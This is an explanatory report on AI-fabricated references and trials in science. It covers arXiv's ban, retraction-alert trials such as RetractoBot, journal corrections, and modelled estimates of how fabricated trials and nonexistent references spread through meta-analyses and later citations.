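In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. 404 Media quotes the announcement's examples, which include hallucinated references and a chatbot's instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment.

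arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained the rule to CERN Courier (2026). An algorithm looks for suspect papers, and readers can report any that get through. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, but some must then submit only work that has passed peer review. This requirement typically ends after three such papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed, but it wouldn't suspend a collaboration of thousands because one member broke the rule.

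arXiv's high standard of evidence should protect authors from most false alarms, but it may also miss many careless authors. A single reference that nobody can find might be a real but obscure work. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. A harsh penalty may deter people even if arXiv seldom applies it, as long as they believe they might be caught.

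### Whether the checks have reduced the problem

The best sign of an effect comes from Grounded AI, the company whose checker Nature used. Its chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that the tool flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop a large share of false references. But the company sells the tool, and the submissions came from pilot programmes that may differ from the published sample. Editors also reject many weak papers for other reasons, which keeps the false references in those papers from being published.

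This need not conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that most unmatched references in bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal version, because that comparison included only manuscripts that a journal eventually published. Most of those papers also predate the current checks.

A publisher could measure the effect of these checks directly by randomly choosing which manuscripts to screen at submission and later counting the nonexistent references in everything it published. It would need to run the test quickly. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that such tools have a short useful life, because AI systems change and authors adapt to the checks.

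## Trials and records of retraction, correction and warning notices

Comparisons with similar papers suggest that retraction prevents at least half of a paper's expected citations, but they can't separate the effect of the notice from that of a scandal. Since retractions can't be randomised, two teams instead randomised a more direct warning, emailing researchers about retracted work they had cited, but the results were disappointing.

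### Emails to the authors of reviews and guidelines

In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues started with 27 retracted osteoporosis and neurology trials from one research group. They found 88 publications that had used these trials as evidence without mentioning a retraction. These were 70 systematic reviews and 18 guidelines, according to The Publication Plan's *Retracted papers* (2023).

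Two researchers independently judged how removing the retracted trials would affect each of the 88 publications. They expected the findings to change in 45, including 39 where the change would be substantial. This share is well above the fifth of meta-analyses that changed in VITALITY. However, the trials all came from one group and may have dominated the reviews that used them, and the researchers estimated the changes instead of recalculating the results.

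Two publications had already been corrected, so the team sent emails about the other 86. For each one, the team chose at random whether to email only the contact author or the journal's editor as well. For publications with several authors, it also chose at random whether to write to one author or up to three. The team sent up to three emails if nobody replied.

Replies came back about 44 of the 86 publications. Writing to several authors raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, but including the editor made no significant difference (52% compared with 48%). After a year, only nine publications had been corrected.

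Contacting extra authors or editors did not lead to more corrections, but the trial was too small to rule out an effect. Even a seven-to-two split of the nine corrections between two halves of the sample would not have been significant (p ≈ 0.08). Every group received at least one email, so the trial can't show how many corrections would have happened without one. In the earlier study by Kataoka and colleagues, where nobody sent alerts, about 4% of affected publications had their results corrected. The emails may therefore account for some of the 10% corrected in this trial, though the two samples differ.

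Half of the publications received a reply from their authors but few were corrected, possibly because replying to an email takes a few minutes, while a correction means redoing the analysis and persuading a journal to publish the result. Avenell and colleagues recommend marking publications that cite retracted work until their authors resolve the concerns, which would warn readers even if the authors did nothing.

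### RetractoBot

A much larger trial tested whether emails reduce later citations of retracted papers. RetractoBot, a program built by the Bennett Institute at Oxford, identifies papers that cite retracted work and emails their authors. According to the institute's project page, *RetractoBot*, people had suggested such emails before but considered them too difficult to send.

In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly divided 15,921 retracted articles into two groups. RetractoBot emailed the citing authors it could find for 7,958 of the articles and sent no emails for the other 7,963. It delivered 246,749 emails in January and February 2024, about 31 per article in the first group. The team then waited three months, to exclude papers already in press, and counted new citations over the following year.

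The emails had no detectable effect on citation rates. The estimated difference was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041). This kind of statistical model normally produces proportional changes on a logarithmic scale, in which case the interval rules out a reduction of more than about 5%. If the figures are instead citations per article, it rules out a reduction of more than about one citation a year for every 18 articles.

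Recipients may still have heeded the warning. RetractoBot emailed people who had already cited an article, but other authors probably account for most of its future citations. Suppose previous citers would have written a tenth of the new citations, and the email persuaded half of them to leave the article out. Total citations would fall by only 5%, which the trial could barely have detected. In the simulations by LaCroix and colleagues, people who hear about a retraction go on to correct others. If the recipients had done this often, the effect should have been larger.

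The three-month wait before the follow-up year was also short. Hsiao and Schneider cite a median publishing delay of 224 days. With that delay, half of the papers submitted on the day the emailing ended would have appeared after mid-September, over four months into the follow-up year. Some authors may also have cited articles in both groups. An email about one retraction could have led them to check their other references, which would have made the two groups more alike.

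Of 15,667 citing authors who answered a survey question, 80.6% said they had been unaware of all the retractions in their email. Only about 6% of the emails led to an answer, and authors who already knew may have had less reason to respond. Many may also have cited the articles before they were retracted. Still, the result suggests that so few papers mention a retraction largely because their authors don't know about it. DeVito and colleagues note that alerts in reference managers may already be reducing citations, in which case emails would have less effect.

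### How a warning reaches a reference manager

Unlike an email, a warning in a reference manager can reach an author who has never cited the retracted paper. Programs such as Zotero and EndNote compare the identifiers in a user's library with a list of retracted papers and mark any matches. Much of the retraction data comes from the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref acquired in 2023 and made free to use. It contained more than 50,000 entries by January 2024. The check can fail if an entry has no identifier, or if the author types a reference straight into the manuscript.

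The warning can also get lost before it reaches the program. In its 2024 guidance, NISO asks publishers to put "RETRACTED" at the start of the paper's title and to publish the notice separately with its own DOI. A label in the title should survive almost any transfer between programs, including a bulk download like the one that triggered no alert in EndNote.

Warnings short of retraction are easier to miss. In 2019, researchers reported 172 nutrition trials to journals. According to Retraction Watch, journals had retracted 23 of these, published expressions of concern about 38 and attached some other notice to 41. In a comment on Retraction Watch's article, the researchers explained that two publishers had posted many notes on the trial papers' web pages, where indexes didn't pick them up. The notices came an average of five years after publication, about when citations to the trials were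 peaking. Citations would have declined soon afterwards anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the notices had any effect.

*Corrections and Retractions*, which presents a November 2026 report from the US National Academies, recommends that publishers make information about every notice free and readable by software, link each notice to the affected article, and have the notice indexed.

### How well the databases agree

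No single list of retractions is complete, but Mohasel Arjomandi's comparison of PubMed and Retraction Watch can be used to estimate how many both missed. PubMed flagged about 89% of the papers it indexed that Retraction Watch listed as retracted. It also flagged 3,205 that Retraction Watch did not list. If PubMed caught the same share of all the retracted papers missing from Retraction Watch, there were about 3,600 such papers, and PubMed missed about 400 of them too.

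The true number is probably higher, because notices in obscure journals are likely to be missing from both sources. The 3,205 may also include a few papers that PubMed flagged by mistake. But the estimate suggests that checking both sources would catch most biomedical retractions. Other fields have no equivalent of PubMed, and even in medicine some indexes, such as CINAHL, mark far fewer retractions.

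### Time limits and interim warnings

A warning also has to come early to be useful. COPE's 2025 guidance tells editors not to wait for institutional investigations or uncooperative authors, but Library Learning Space notes that it sets no fixed timeframe. The National Academies' report recommends that editorial reviews of concerns about a single paper take 12 weeks in most cases and almost never more than six months, according to 文 (2026), in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*. If journals now take about 22 months from complaint to first correction, as the estimate cited in VITALITY suggests, a 12-week review would bring the warning forward by about 19 months. In LaCroix and colleagues' simulations, delay sometimes helped, but only when people soon stopped sharing news.

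When a credible problem will take several months to resolve, COPE recommends that editors publish an expression of concern before the review ends. Retraction Watch explains that the case can then end with no change, a correction or retraction, or a statement that the editors couldn't resolve the concern. An unresolved case can leave readers with a permanent warning and no answer. Retraction Watch's *‘The exploitation still remains’* reports that Springer Nature also plans to publish expressions of concern about books, after 210 book-related investigations in 2025.

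The time limits are only recommendations. The research ethicist C. K. Gunsalus welcomed the specific timetable but warned that some of the report's other advice repeats norms that are hard to enforce. Nobody can tell whether a journal has met a deadline unless it discloses when it first heard of the problem, which journals seldom do.

### What journals have done about nonexistent references

When the Lancet audit came out, 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted. The cases that attracted attention had more varied outcomes.

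| Publication | References that appear not to exist | Action by the journal or publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary on the ageing brain, *PNAS* | Most of more than ten | Retracted it after nine months |
| Study of fertility in Hong Kong | Some | Retracted it after two months |
| Article in *Disability Studies Quarterly* | 6, in 117 footnotes | Retracted it |
| Article on private equity in autism services | Nearly two thirds | Retracted it |
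| Article in *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* | 5 of 17 | Added a note after six days, then nothing for almost a year |
| Editorial in *Journal of Further and Higher Education* | At least 9 of 31, including real works with wrong details | Opened an investigation |

The first two cases come from 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？因为虚假引用，他们的文章被知名期刊撤了*. The people who wrote the *PNAS* commentary said they had given Microsoft's Copilot a set of PubMed numbers and asked it to format the references. They didn't check what it produced. The journal retracted the commentary in July 2026, also because they had used AI to make a figure, against its rules. If the PubMed numbers were right, the intended sources exist and a correction could have restored them.

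A similar lapse may explain the fabricated reference in the *DARU* article, which criticised websites where readers discuss flaws in published papers. Its last author, also the journal's editor-in-chief, said that two co-authors had used ChatGPT to check the references and that this had caused problems. In Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025), the publisher described the case as complex because another organisation owns the journal. According to the November 2025 note, action would follow an investigation. The article was still unchanged when Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) came out.

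In *Editors' Introduction*, Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch (2026) explain that a reader wrote to *Disability Studies Quarterly* two weeks after it published an article, saying that the article cited her for something she hadn't written. The editors then checked all 117 footnotes and found five more false citations. The author had added all six after the first round of peer review, using AI to make the article look better supported. The journal now requires DOI links wherever they exist, so that copyeditors can check references more easily.

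The editor also wrote to the six scholars whom the article had falsely cited. One of them, the Harvard historian Sarah Richardson, praised this step in Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) and said she suspected most such citations are never discovered. Scholars named in false references are well placed to spot them, since they know what they have written. Guillaume Cabanac found the false citation of his work through a Google Scholar alert, according to Naddaf and Quill. This kind of detection doesn't work when the cited author is invented.

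### Whether one nonexistent reference justifies retraction

Howard Bauchner, a former editor of the medical journal JAMA, argued in a commentary published with the Lancet audit that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference, because inventing references is misconduct. Topaz and his co-authors proposed correcting or retracting a paper when false references affect its conclusions. 李 and 梅 report that Topaz's group also wants databases to record fabricated references as a separate category of problem.

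Bauchner's rule would be simple to apply and might deter careless authors. A nonexistent reference also shows that the author cited something without reading it, which is a reason to doubt the rest of the paper. This seems to be why editors retracted the Cureus paper that cited bixonimania.

A reference is better evidence of how an author wrote the introduction than of how they collected the data. Suppose a genuine trial of lorvanil, the imaginary sleep drug, enrolled 240 nurses, and its introduction cites the invented article by Halvorsen and Ito. If the journal retracted the trial, systematic reviewers would probably exclude it and lose sound data. A correction would remove the false support and keep the results. A commentary or historical article is different because its cited sources may be most of its evidence.

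The rule could also overwhelm journals. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 implies about 8,140 nonexistent references a month in PMC. If affected papers averaged 1.44 each, as in the Lancet audit, journals would need to retract about 68,000 papers a year, five times the number that received their first retraction notice in the record year of 2023. The Lancet audit's own count is far more manageable, at 2,810 papers over about three years.

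Current guidance allows either approach. COPE lists undisclosed use of AI among the forms of misrepresentation that warrant retraction. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the scholarly publishers' association ALPSP, adds that COPE also supports retraction when citation manipulation or a paper mill has compromised the publication process. An editor could reasonably apply these rules to an author who deliberately invented references, but they fit less well when software garbled one entry.

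The National Academies' report recommends that editors decide whether a paper is reliable, while institutions separately investigate misconduct. This makes it easier to correct a paper quickly, without first establishing whether the author meant to deceive anyone. It also means that clearing an author of misconduct doesn't show that the text is reliable. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports that Sweden's research misconduct committee dismissed a case over alleged hallucinated references in a book, but the committee's task was to judge the author's conduct.

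The National Academies had to correct their own report before releasing it. Staff had added references during revisions after peer review, and nobody had done a final check. Some of the references gave the wrong first names for authors. Blizovsky (2026), writing on the Israeli site Hayadan, reports that the magazine Science had found references that looked fabricated. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) says that all the cited works were real and relevant. The organisation checked every citation, fixed the errors and published the report five days late. As in the *Disability Studies Quarterly* case, the errors entered after peer review, so a check at submission would have missed them.

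Correcting a false reference can take more than deleting it. An editorial in *Journal of Further and Higher Education* paraphrased an article by Melanie Baak and colleagues but credited a nonexistent paper by someone else, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. Deleting the false reference alone would leave their ideas uncredited. A good correction identifies the real source, or withdraws the statement if there isn't one.

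### Why every citing paper needs its own correction

If 40 papers cite a fabricated lorvanil trial, the journal that published the trial can issue one retraction notice, and reference managers can then warn anyone who has it in their library. But no journal ever published the article by Halvorsen and Ito, so it has no editor to retract it and no DOI to attach a warning to, and it won't appear in a retraction database. If 40 papers cite that article, their journals have to publish 40 separate corrections.

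If journals corrected one in ten of these papers, roughly the rate in Avenell's trial, 36 would still contain the reference for later authors to copy. Correcting the first paper to cite it wouldn't alert those who cited it later. Google Scholar might also keep its citation-only entry for the reference, since the remaining papers would still cite it.

Journals that retract papers for citing nonexistent references can prevent some copying by acting early. The Transmitter's *Article defending private equity involvement in autism services retracted* found only one work citing the retracted article, and that work criticised it. But the retraction notice applies only to the article, and any of its nonexistent references could also appear elsewhere.

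A shared list of known nonexistent references would partly solve this. Each correction could give the false reference in full, and checking software could compare new manuscripts with the list. A match would be much stronger evidence that a reference is false than a failed search. The list would need a way to remove mistakes, because if a real report from a small publisher were added, every journal using the list could reject it.

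### Repairing a pooled estimate

Anyone can remove a retracted trial from a simple meta-analysis, even without the other trials' data. Let *Y* be the published pooled effect and *W* its total weight, 1/SE². Let *y* and *w* be the effect and weight of the retracted trial. The corrected effect is

(*W* × *Y* − *w* × *y*) / (*W* − *w*),

with a standard error of 1/√(*W* − *w*).

For example, the six lorvanil trials in the earlier comparison with VITALITY gave a pooled gain of 11.7 minutes of sleep, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 21.3. The interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 4.9 and *W* is about 0.042. The invented trial reported a gain of 45 minutes with a standard error of 12, so *w* is about 0.007. Removing it leaves a gain of about 5 minutes, with an interval from −5.5 to 15.5. Pooling the five real trials from scratch gives the same result.

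This shortcut works only for a fixed-effect analysis. A random-effects analysis also estimates how much the true effects differ between trials, and removing one trial changes that estimate and every remaining weight. Reviewers can make re-analysis easier by publishing each trial's numbers with their calculations. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions*, the VITALITY paper, shows that outsiders can redo analyses on a large scale. The review's authors or journal still have to correct the published version after a result is recalculated.

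Living systematic reviews offer a more lasting repair. A team regularly searches for new evidence and updates the results, so it is already in place when a journal retracts a trial. The usual search looks for new trials, but a retraction changes the status of an old one, so the team also has to check the trials already included against current retraction data. Software could run that check every month, but people would still have to recalculate the results and reconsider the conclusions.

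Keeping a review up to date takes a lot of work, so it suits questions where new trials appear often or the stakes are high. Most of the reviews in VITALITY appeared before any of their trials had been retracted, so updating could still have helped them. For suspicious trials that journals haven't retracted, reviewers can publish the result both with and without them. A guideline panel could then see whether its recommendation depends on the doubtful trials before any journal decides whether to retract them.

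## A worked estimate of how far AI-fabricated claims could spread

Nobody has counted the AI-fabricated trials in the medical literature, so any estimate of their reach must rely on evidence about other papers. Nonexistent references are better documented, but it is unclear how often authors copy them. Fabricated trials and nonexistent references need separate estimates because, of the two, only a fabricated trial can enter a meta-analysis.

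Each input below is *measured* if somebody has counted the thing being estimated, *borrowed* if somebody has counted only something similar, and *assumed* if it is just a plausible value.

### A thousand fabricated trials

Suppose that journals publish 1,000 trials invented with a language model (assumed), and that these spread like the 1,330 retracted trials in VITALITY (borrowed).

| | Retracted trials in VITALITY | Per 1,000 fabricated trials |
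|---|---|---|
| Trials pooled in at least one review | 312 | 235 |
| Reviews that pooled a trial | 847 | 640 |
| Meta-analyses in those reviews | 4,095 | 3,080 |
| Meta-analyses substantially changed | 218 | 164 |
| Guideline documents that used the changed reviews | 157 | 118 |

About 765 of the 1,000 trials would not appear in any of these reviews. The 164 substantially changed meta-analyses would come from only about 51 reviews.

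A substantial change here means a change in both direction and significance. Xu and colleagues included meta-analyses with no trials left, which could account for up to 154 of the 164. Counting every change in direction or significance would raise the total to about 650.

As in VITALITY, the 118 guideline documents would not necessarily depend on the changed results.

### How many fabricated papers there are

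The number of trials is the least certain input. The best evidence on fabricated papers in general comes from paper mills. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) combined several investigators' lists into a set of 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles. The yearly number of these articles was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retractions and every 15 years for scientific articles overall. Five years of growth at those rates would multiply suspected mill papers by ten and retractions by less than three.

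This doesn't show what AI has added. Richardson and colleagues extrapolated from 2020 onwards, so the trend they measured mostly predates ChatGPT. Part of it may also reflect closer scrutiny of papers that would once have gone unnoticed.

Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a classifier on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper mill publications and of papers presumed genuine. They used it to screen 2.6 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 9.87% of them, including more than 10% of the 2022 papers in the highest-impact tenth of journals. The annual number flagged peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. If it had kept doubling every 1.5 years, it would have reached about two and a half times its 2022 level by 2024.

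The decline could mean that publishers were stopping more mill papers, or that PubMed had not yet listed all the recent ones. Mills may also have switched to language models, whose text the classifier had not learned to recognise, so it is hard to tell whether the number of fabrications fell.

The classifier also wrongly flagged about 4% of presumed genuine papers in one test and about 0.9% in a larger one. Correcting for these errors and for the mill papers it missed gives a true share of mill papers of roughly 7% based on the first test, or 10% based on the second. The higher figure may be closer, because the classifier flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, when mills were probably rare.

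Neither study counts fabricated trials, and Scancar and colleagues excluded clinical trials. VITALITY allows a rough estimate because 172 of its retracted trials came from paper mills. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected mill papers that Richardson and colleagues could find in OpenAlex. If journals had retracted the same share of suspected mill trials, those 172 would imply about 600. A thousand is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for mill trials of all kinds, but people wrote many of them without AI. The number invented with language models could be far smaller, or larger if most have escaped suspicion.

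### Changing one input at a time

| Change | Status of the new input | Reviews that pool a fabricated trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | Borrowed | 640 |
| 100 trials instead of 1,000 | Assumed | 64 |
| 10,000 trials instead of 1,000 | Assumed | Up to 6,400 |
| 10 citations per trial instead of 38 | Assumed | 170 |
| Trials in groups of three that share the same reviews | Assumed | 210 |
| No trial ever retracted | Borrowed | 1,000 |

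AI-made trials may appear in obscure journals and so receive fewer citations than the trials in VITALITY, which averaged 38 each in Google Scholar. If AI-made trials averaged 10, and reviewers pooled trials in proportion to their citations, the estimated total would fall from 640 reviews to 170. This probably overstates the effect of obscurity, because systematic reviewers search by topic and can find a trial that nobody has cited. They are much more likely to miss a trial if the main databases don't cover its journal.

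The estimate for trials that journals never retract depends on how many reviews a retraction notice stops from using a trial. Per 1,000 trials, VITALITY's rates imply about 393 reviews published before any of their trials had been retracted and 244 published afterwards. The estimate assumes that a notice stops 60% of the later reviews from using the trial, a figure borrowed from the fall in citations in Mohasel Arjomandi's comparison. Without notices, there would then have been about 610 later reviews instead of 244, for a total of about 1,000.

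The number of trials matters most because it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. Of the other inputs, how easily reviewers find the trials changes the estimate most.

### Many fabricated trials on one question

The number of changed results also depends on whether the fabricated trials address the same questions. Suppose five genuine trials of lorvanil, the imaginary sleep drug, find no effect on average, and each fabricated trial reports 25 extra minutes of sleep. Each trial's estimate has a standard error of 12 minutes.

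In a fixed-effect meta-analysis, one fabricated trial raises the pooled gain to 4.2 minutes and two raise it to 7.1, but neither result is statistically significant. Three raise it to 9.4 minutes (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 17.7), which is significant. If 1,000 fabricated trials were spread evenly over 1,000 questions like this one, none of the pooled results would become significant. The same trials would produce 333 false findings in groups of three but only 100 in groups of ten, because seven trials in each group of ten would be unnecessary.

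Most of the meta-analyses in VITALITY contained one retracted trial, so its rates mostly reflect scattered fabrications. But paper mills favour some subjects. Scancar and colleagues' classifier flagged 22% of papers on gastric cancer, more than twice the overall share. Richardson and colleagues found that retraction rates peaked at about 4% for research on microRNAs and cancer but were about 0.1% for the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9.

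Language models could reduce this clustering or increase it. A mill that relies on a template has a reason to stay with one subject, but a mill that uses a model could easily move to new ones. But a company or researcher wanting to promote a drug could use a model to fabricate several trials of it, and three or four might be enough if few honest trials existed.

### What would protect reviews from fabricated trials

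Faster retraction helps only with trials that journals eventually retract. Richardson and colleagues expect that only about 25% of suspected mill papers will ever be retracted, and even this may be too high for mill papers in general. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over 20 years, while the Retraction Watch database contained 64,457 retractions of every kind in June 2025, equal to about 16% of that estimate.

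The next table is for a scenario in which journals retract 250 of the 1,000 fabricated trials and never retract the other 750. At the rates above, about 910 reviews would pool a fabricated trial if nothing else changed.

| Measure | Uncorrected reviews with a fabricated trial | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 910 | – |
| Alerts lead to corrections in a tenth of the reviews with retracted trials | 895 | 2% |
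| Journals retract trials in half the time | 880 | 3% |
| Reviewers exclude every trial already retracted | 850 | 7% |
| Journals retract half of the trials instead of a quarter | 820 | 10% |
| Journals retract half, and reviewers exclude them | 700 | 23% |
| Journals stop 30% of the trials before publication | 640 | 30% |

The estimated effect of alerts comes from Avenell's trial and may be too high, since some of those corrections might have happened anyway. The calculation for faster retraction assumes that reviews appeared at a steady rate before the notice. The figures for all the other improvements are assumptions.

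Retraction checks become more useful as journals retract a larger share of fabricated trials. If journals retracted all of them, as they did by definition in VITALITY, excluding trials that were already retracted would prevent 38% of the affected reviews instead of 7%.

Stopping trials before publication has the largest effect in the table, partly because 30% is an ambitious target. However, some rejected trials would be published elsewhere. Richardson and colleagues describe a business called ARDA that offered guaranteed publication in a changing list of journals, which grew from 14 in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. ARDA replaced a group of titles that a major index had dropped. If half of the rejected trials were published in another journal, the reduction would be 15%.

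Journals could improve their chances of catching suspect papers by looking at which editors accept them. At *PLOS ONE*, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors with unusual patterns of retracted or criticised papers. They made up 0.25% of all editors and had handled 1.3% of all articles, but 30% of the articles that were later retracted. An investigation could sensibly start with their other decisions.

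Reviewers can also exclude suspicious trials that no journal has retracted. If integrity checks excluded 30% of fabricated trials, the benefit would be the same as stopping 30% before publication, and submitting a trial to another journal wouldn't avoid the checks. However, reviewers would sometimes exclude genuine trials with poor records.

### A growth model for nonexistent references

Let *c* be the average number of new copies that each nonexistent reference produces in a year, and let *d* be the share that publishers remove in a year by correcting or retracting the papers. If there are *N*₀ references to begin with and no new inventions, the number after *t* years is

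*N*₀ × e^((*c* − *d*)*t*).

If *d* were 2% a year, 1,000 references would fall to about 900 after ten years with *c* at 1%, stay at 1,000 with *c* at 2%, and grow to about 2,200 with *c* at 10%.

Models also keep inventing references. If *I* new ones enter the literature each year, the number after *t* years, starting from zero, is

*I* × (e^((*c* − *d*)*t*) − 1) / (*c* − *d*),

or *I* × *t* when *c* and *d* are equal. In that case, publishers remove old references as fast as authors copy them, but the total still grows because of the new inventions.

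In the model, every reference is equally likely to be copied, however old it is. But authors copy fewer references from older papers. If a paper stops being a source after about five years on average, this slows copying as much as removing another 20% of references a year. The number of references in papers still used as sources would then grow through copying alone only if *c* were above about 22%, although the old references would remain in print.

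### Evidence for the three rates

Studies have measured the number of new references, *I*, but not precisely. Zhao and colleagues estimated about 147,000 in 2025 across four collections, while the Lancet audit found far fewer. Estimates for the same conferences also vary. *GhostCite* found at least one invalid reference in 1.61% of 2025 papers from eight AI and security conferences. Russinovich and colleagues found at least two probable fabrications in about 5% of 2025 papers from NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two of the eight. Their definition includes real works listed with substantially wrong authors, which may explain part of the difference.

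The future value of *I* is even less certain. According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, the Lancet audit found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. But in several tests, newer models invented fewer references. If copying equalled removal and *I* fell by 30% each year from 147,000, about 480,000 fabricated references would accumulate over ten years. If *I* stayed at 147,000, the total would be 1.47 million.

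The removal rate, *d*, is based on the Lancet audit, which found that 98.4% of the papers it flagged remained uncorrected. Judging by the audit's yearly rates, those papers had been published for roughly ten months on average, so publishers were acting on about 2% a year. That rate could rise now that the audit has drawn attention to the problem.

No one has measured the copying rate, *c*, directly. The ten most repeated invalid titles in *GhostCite* appeared 48 times, so at least 38 of its 739 invalid references were repeats. If the papers had been out for about two years on average, *c* would be about 2.6% a year. But *GhostCite* covered only copies in the eight conferences. The most repeated title appeared in 16 of their papers and had 220 citations in Google Scholar. If the other titles had the same ratio of Google Scholar citations to conference papers, *c* would be about 35% a year.

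That figure is probably too high for a nonexistent work. The most repeated title was an incorrect one for a real, popular paper. A conference website's "cite" button produced the same error, so many authors may have picked it up independently. In the *GhostCite* survey of researchers, 72.6% said they relied on Google Scholar's cite button for references, and only 4.8% said they copied entries from other papers.

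A single reference can still spread quickly. The one that Tay traced back to 2019 had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Growth from one citation to 43 in six years would mean that *c* exceeded *d* by about 63 percentage points a year. But this case attracted attention because it had so many citations, and language models may have generated the reference anew in some of the citing papers.

Retraction Watch reports that review articles in the Lancet audit had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. Authors often look for references in reviews, so fabricated references in them may be copied more often than average.

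### What would reduce the number of nonexistent references

The table shows how many nonexistent references would accumulate over ten years, starting from zero, with a constant 147,000 new ones a year and a removal rate of 2%. The constant inflow and the three copying rates are assumptions.

| Measure | *c* = 2% | *c* = 10% | *c* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 million | 2.25 million | 8.1 million |
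| Halve new inventions | 0.74 million | 1.13 million | 4.1 million |
| Halve copying | 1.40 million | 1.71 million | 3.0 million |
| Raise removal from 2% to 10% a year | 1.01 million | 1.47 million | 4.7 million |
| Halve both new inventions and copying | 0.70 million | 0.86 million | 1.5 million |

When copying is rare, the total depends mostly on how many references models invent, so preventing copies achieves little. At a copying rate of 30%, halving that rate reduces the total more than halving the number of newly invented references. Which measure is more effective therefore depends on the copying rate, *c*, the rate with the weakest evidence.

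Checking reference lists before publication can reduce both newly invented and copied false references, because the same search can catch either. Russinovich and colleagues report a cost of four cents a paper, so scanning the roughly 800,000 papers a year covered by the Lancet audit would cost about $32,000. Having people investigate the flagged references would add a much larger cost. A checker that accepts citation-only entries would miss many copied references, so it would reduce copying by less than the table suggests.

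To raise the removal rate to 10%, publishers would have to correct papers about five times as quickly as they do now. Faster correction would help most with references already in print, which a check on new manuscripts can't remove.

### What the estimates leave out

The largest omission is miscitations. When Jeong's search agents cited papers, they produced 15 to 23 miscitations for every nonexistent reference, depending on which model judged them. That ratio can't simply be applied to the 147,000 nonexistent references in Zhao and colleagues' estimate, because many of those probably came from models without search.

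Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations were a bigger problem than wholly invented ones. He also criticised the Lancet audit for treating all references alike. A nonexistent reference for a dose can do more harm than one for the remark that sleep matters, but the growth model counts them equally.

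The trial estimate also omits fabricated laboratory studies and observational research. These seldom enter a meta-analysis of trials, but they can lead researchers to test a useless drug on patients. The resulting trial would be genuine, so a search for fabricated trials would not reveal that it was based on fabricated research.
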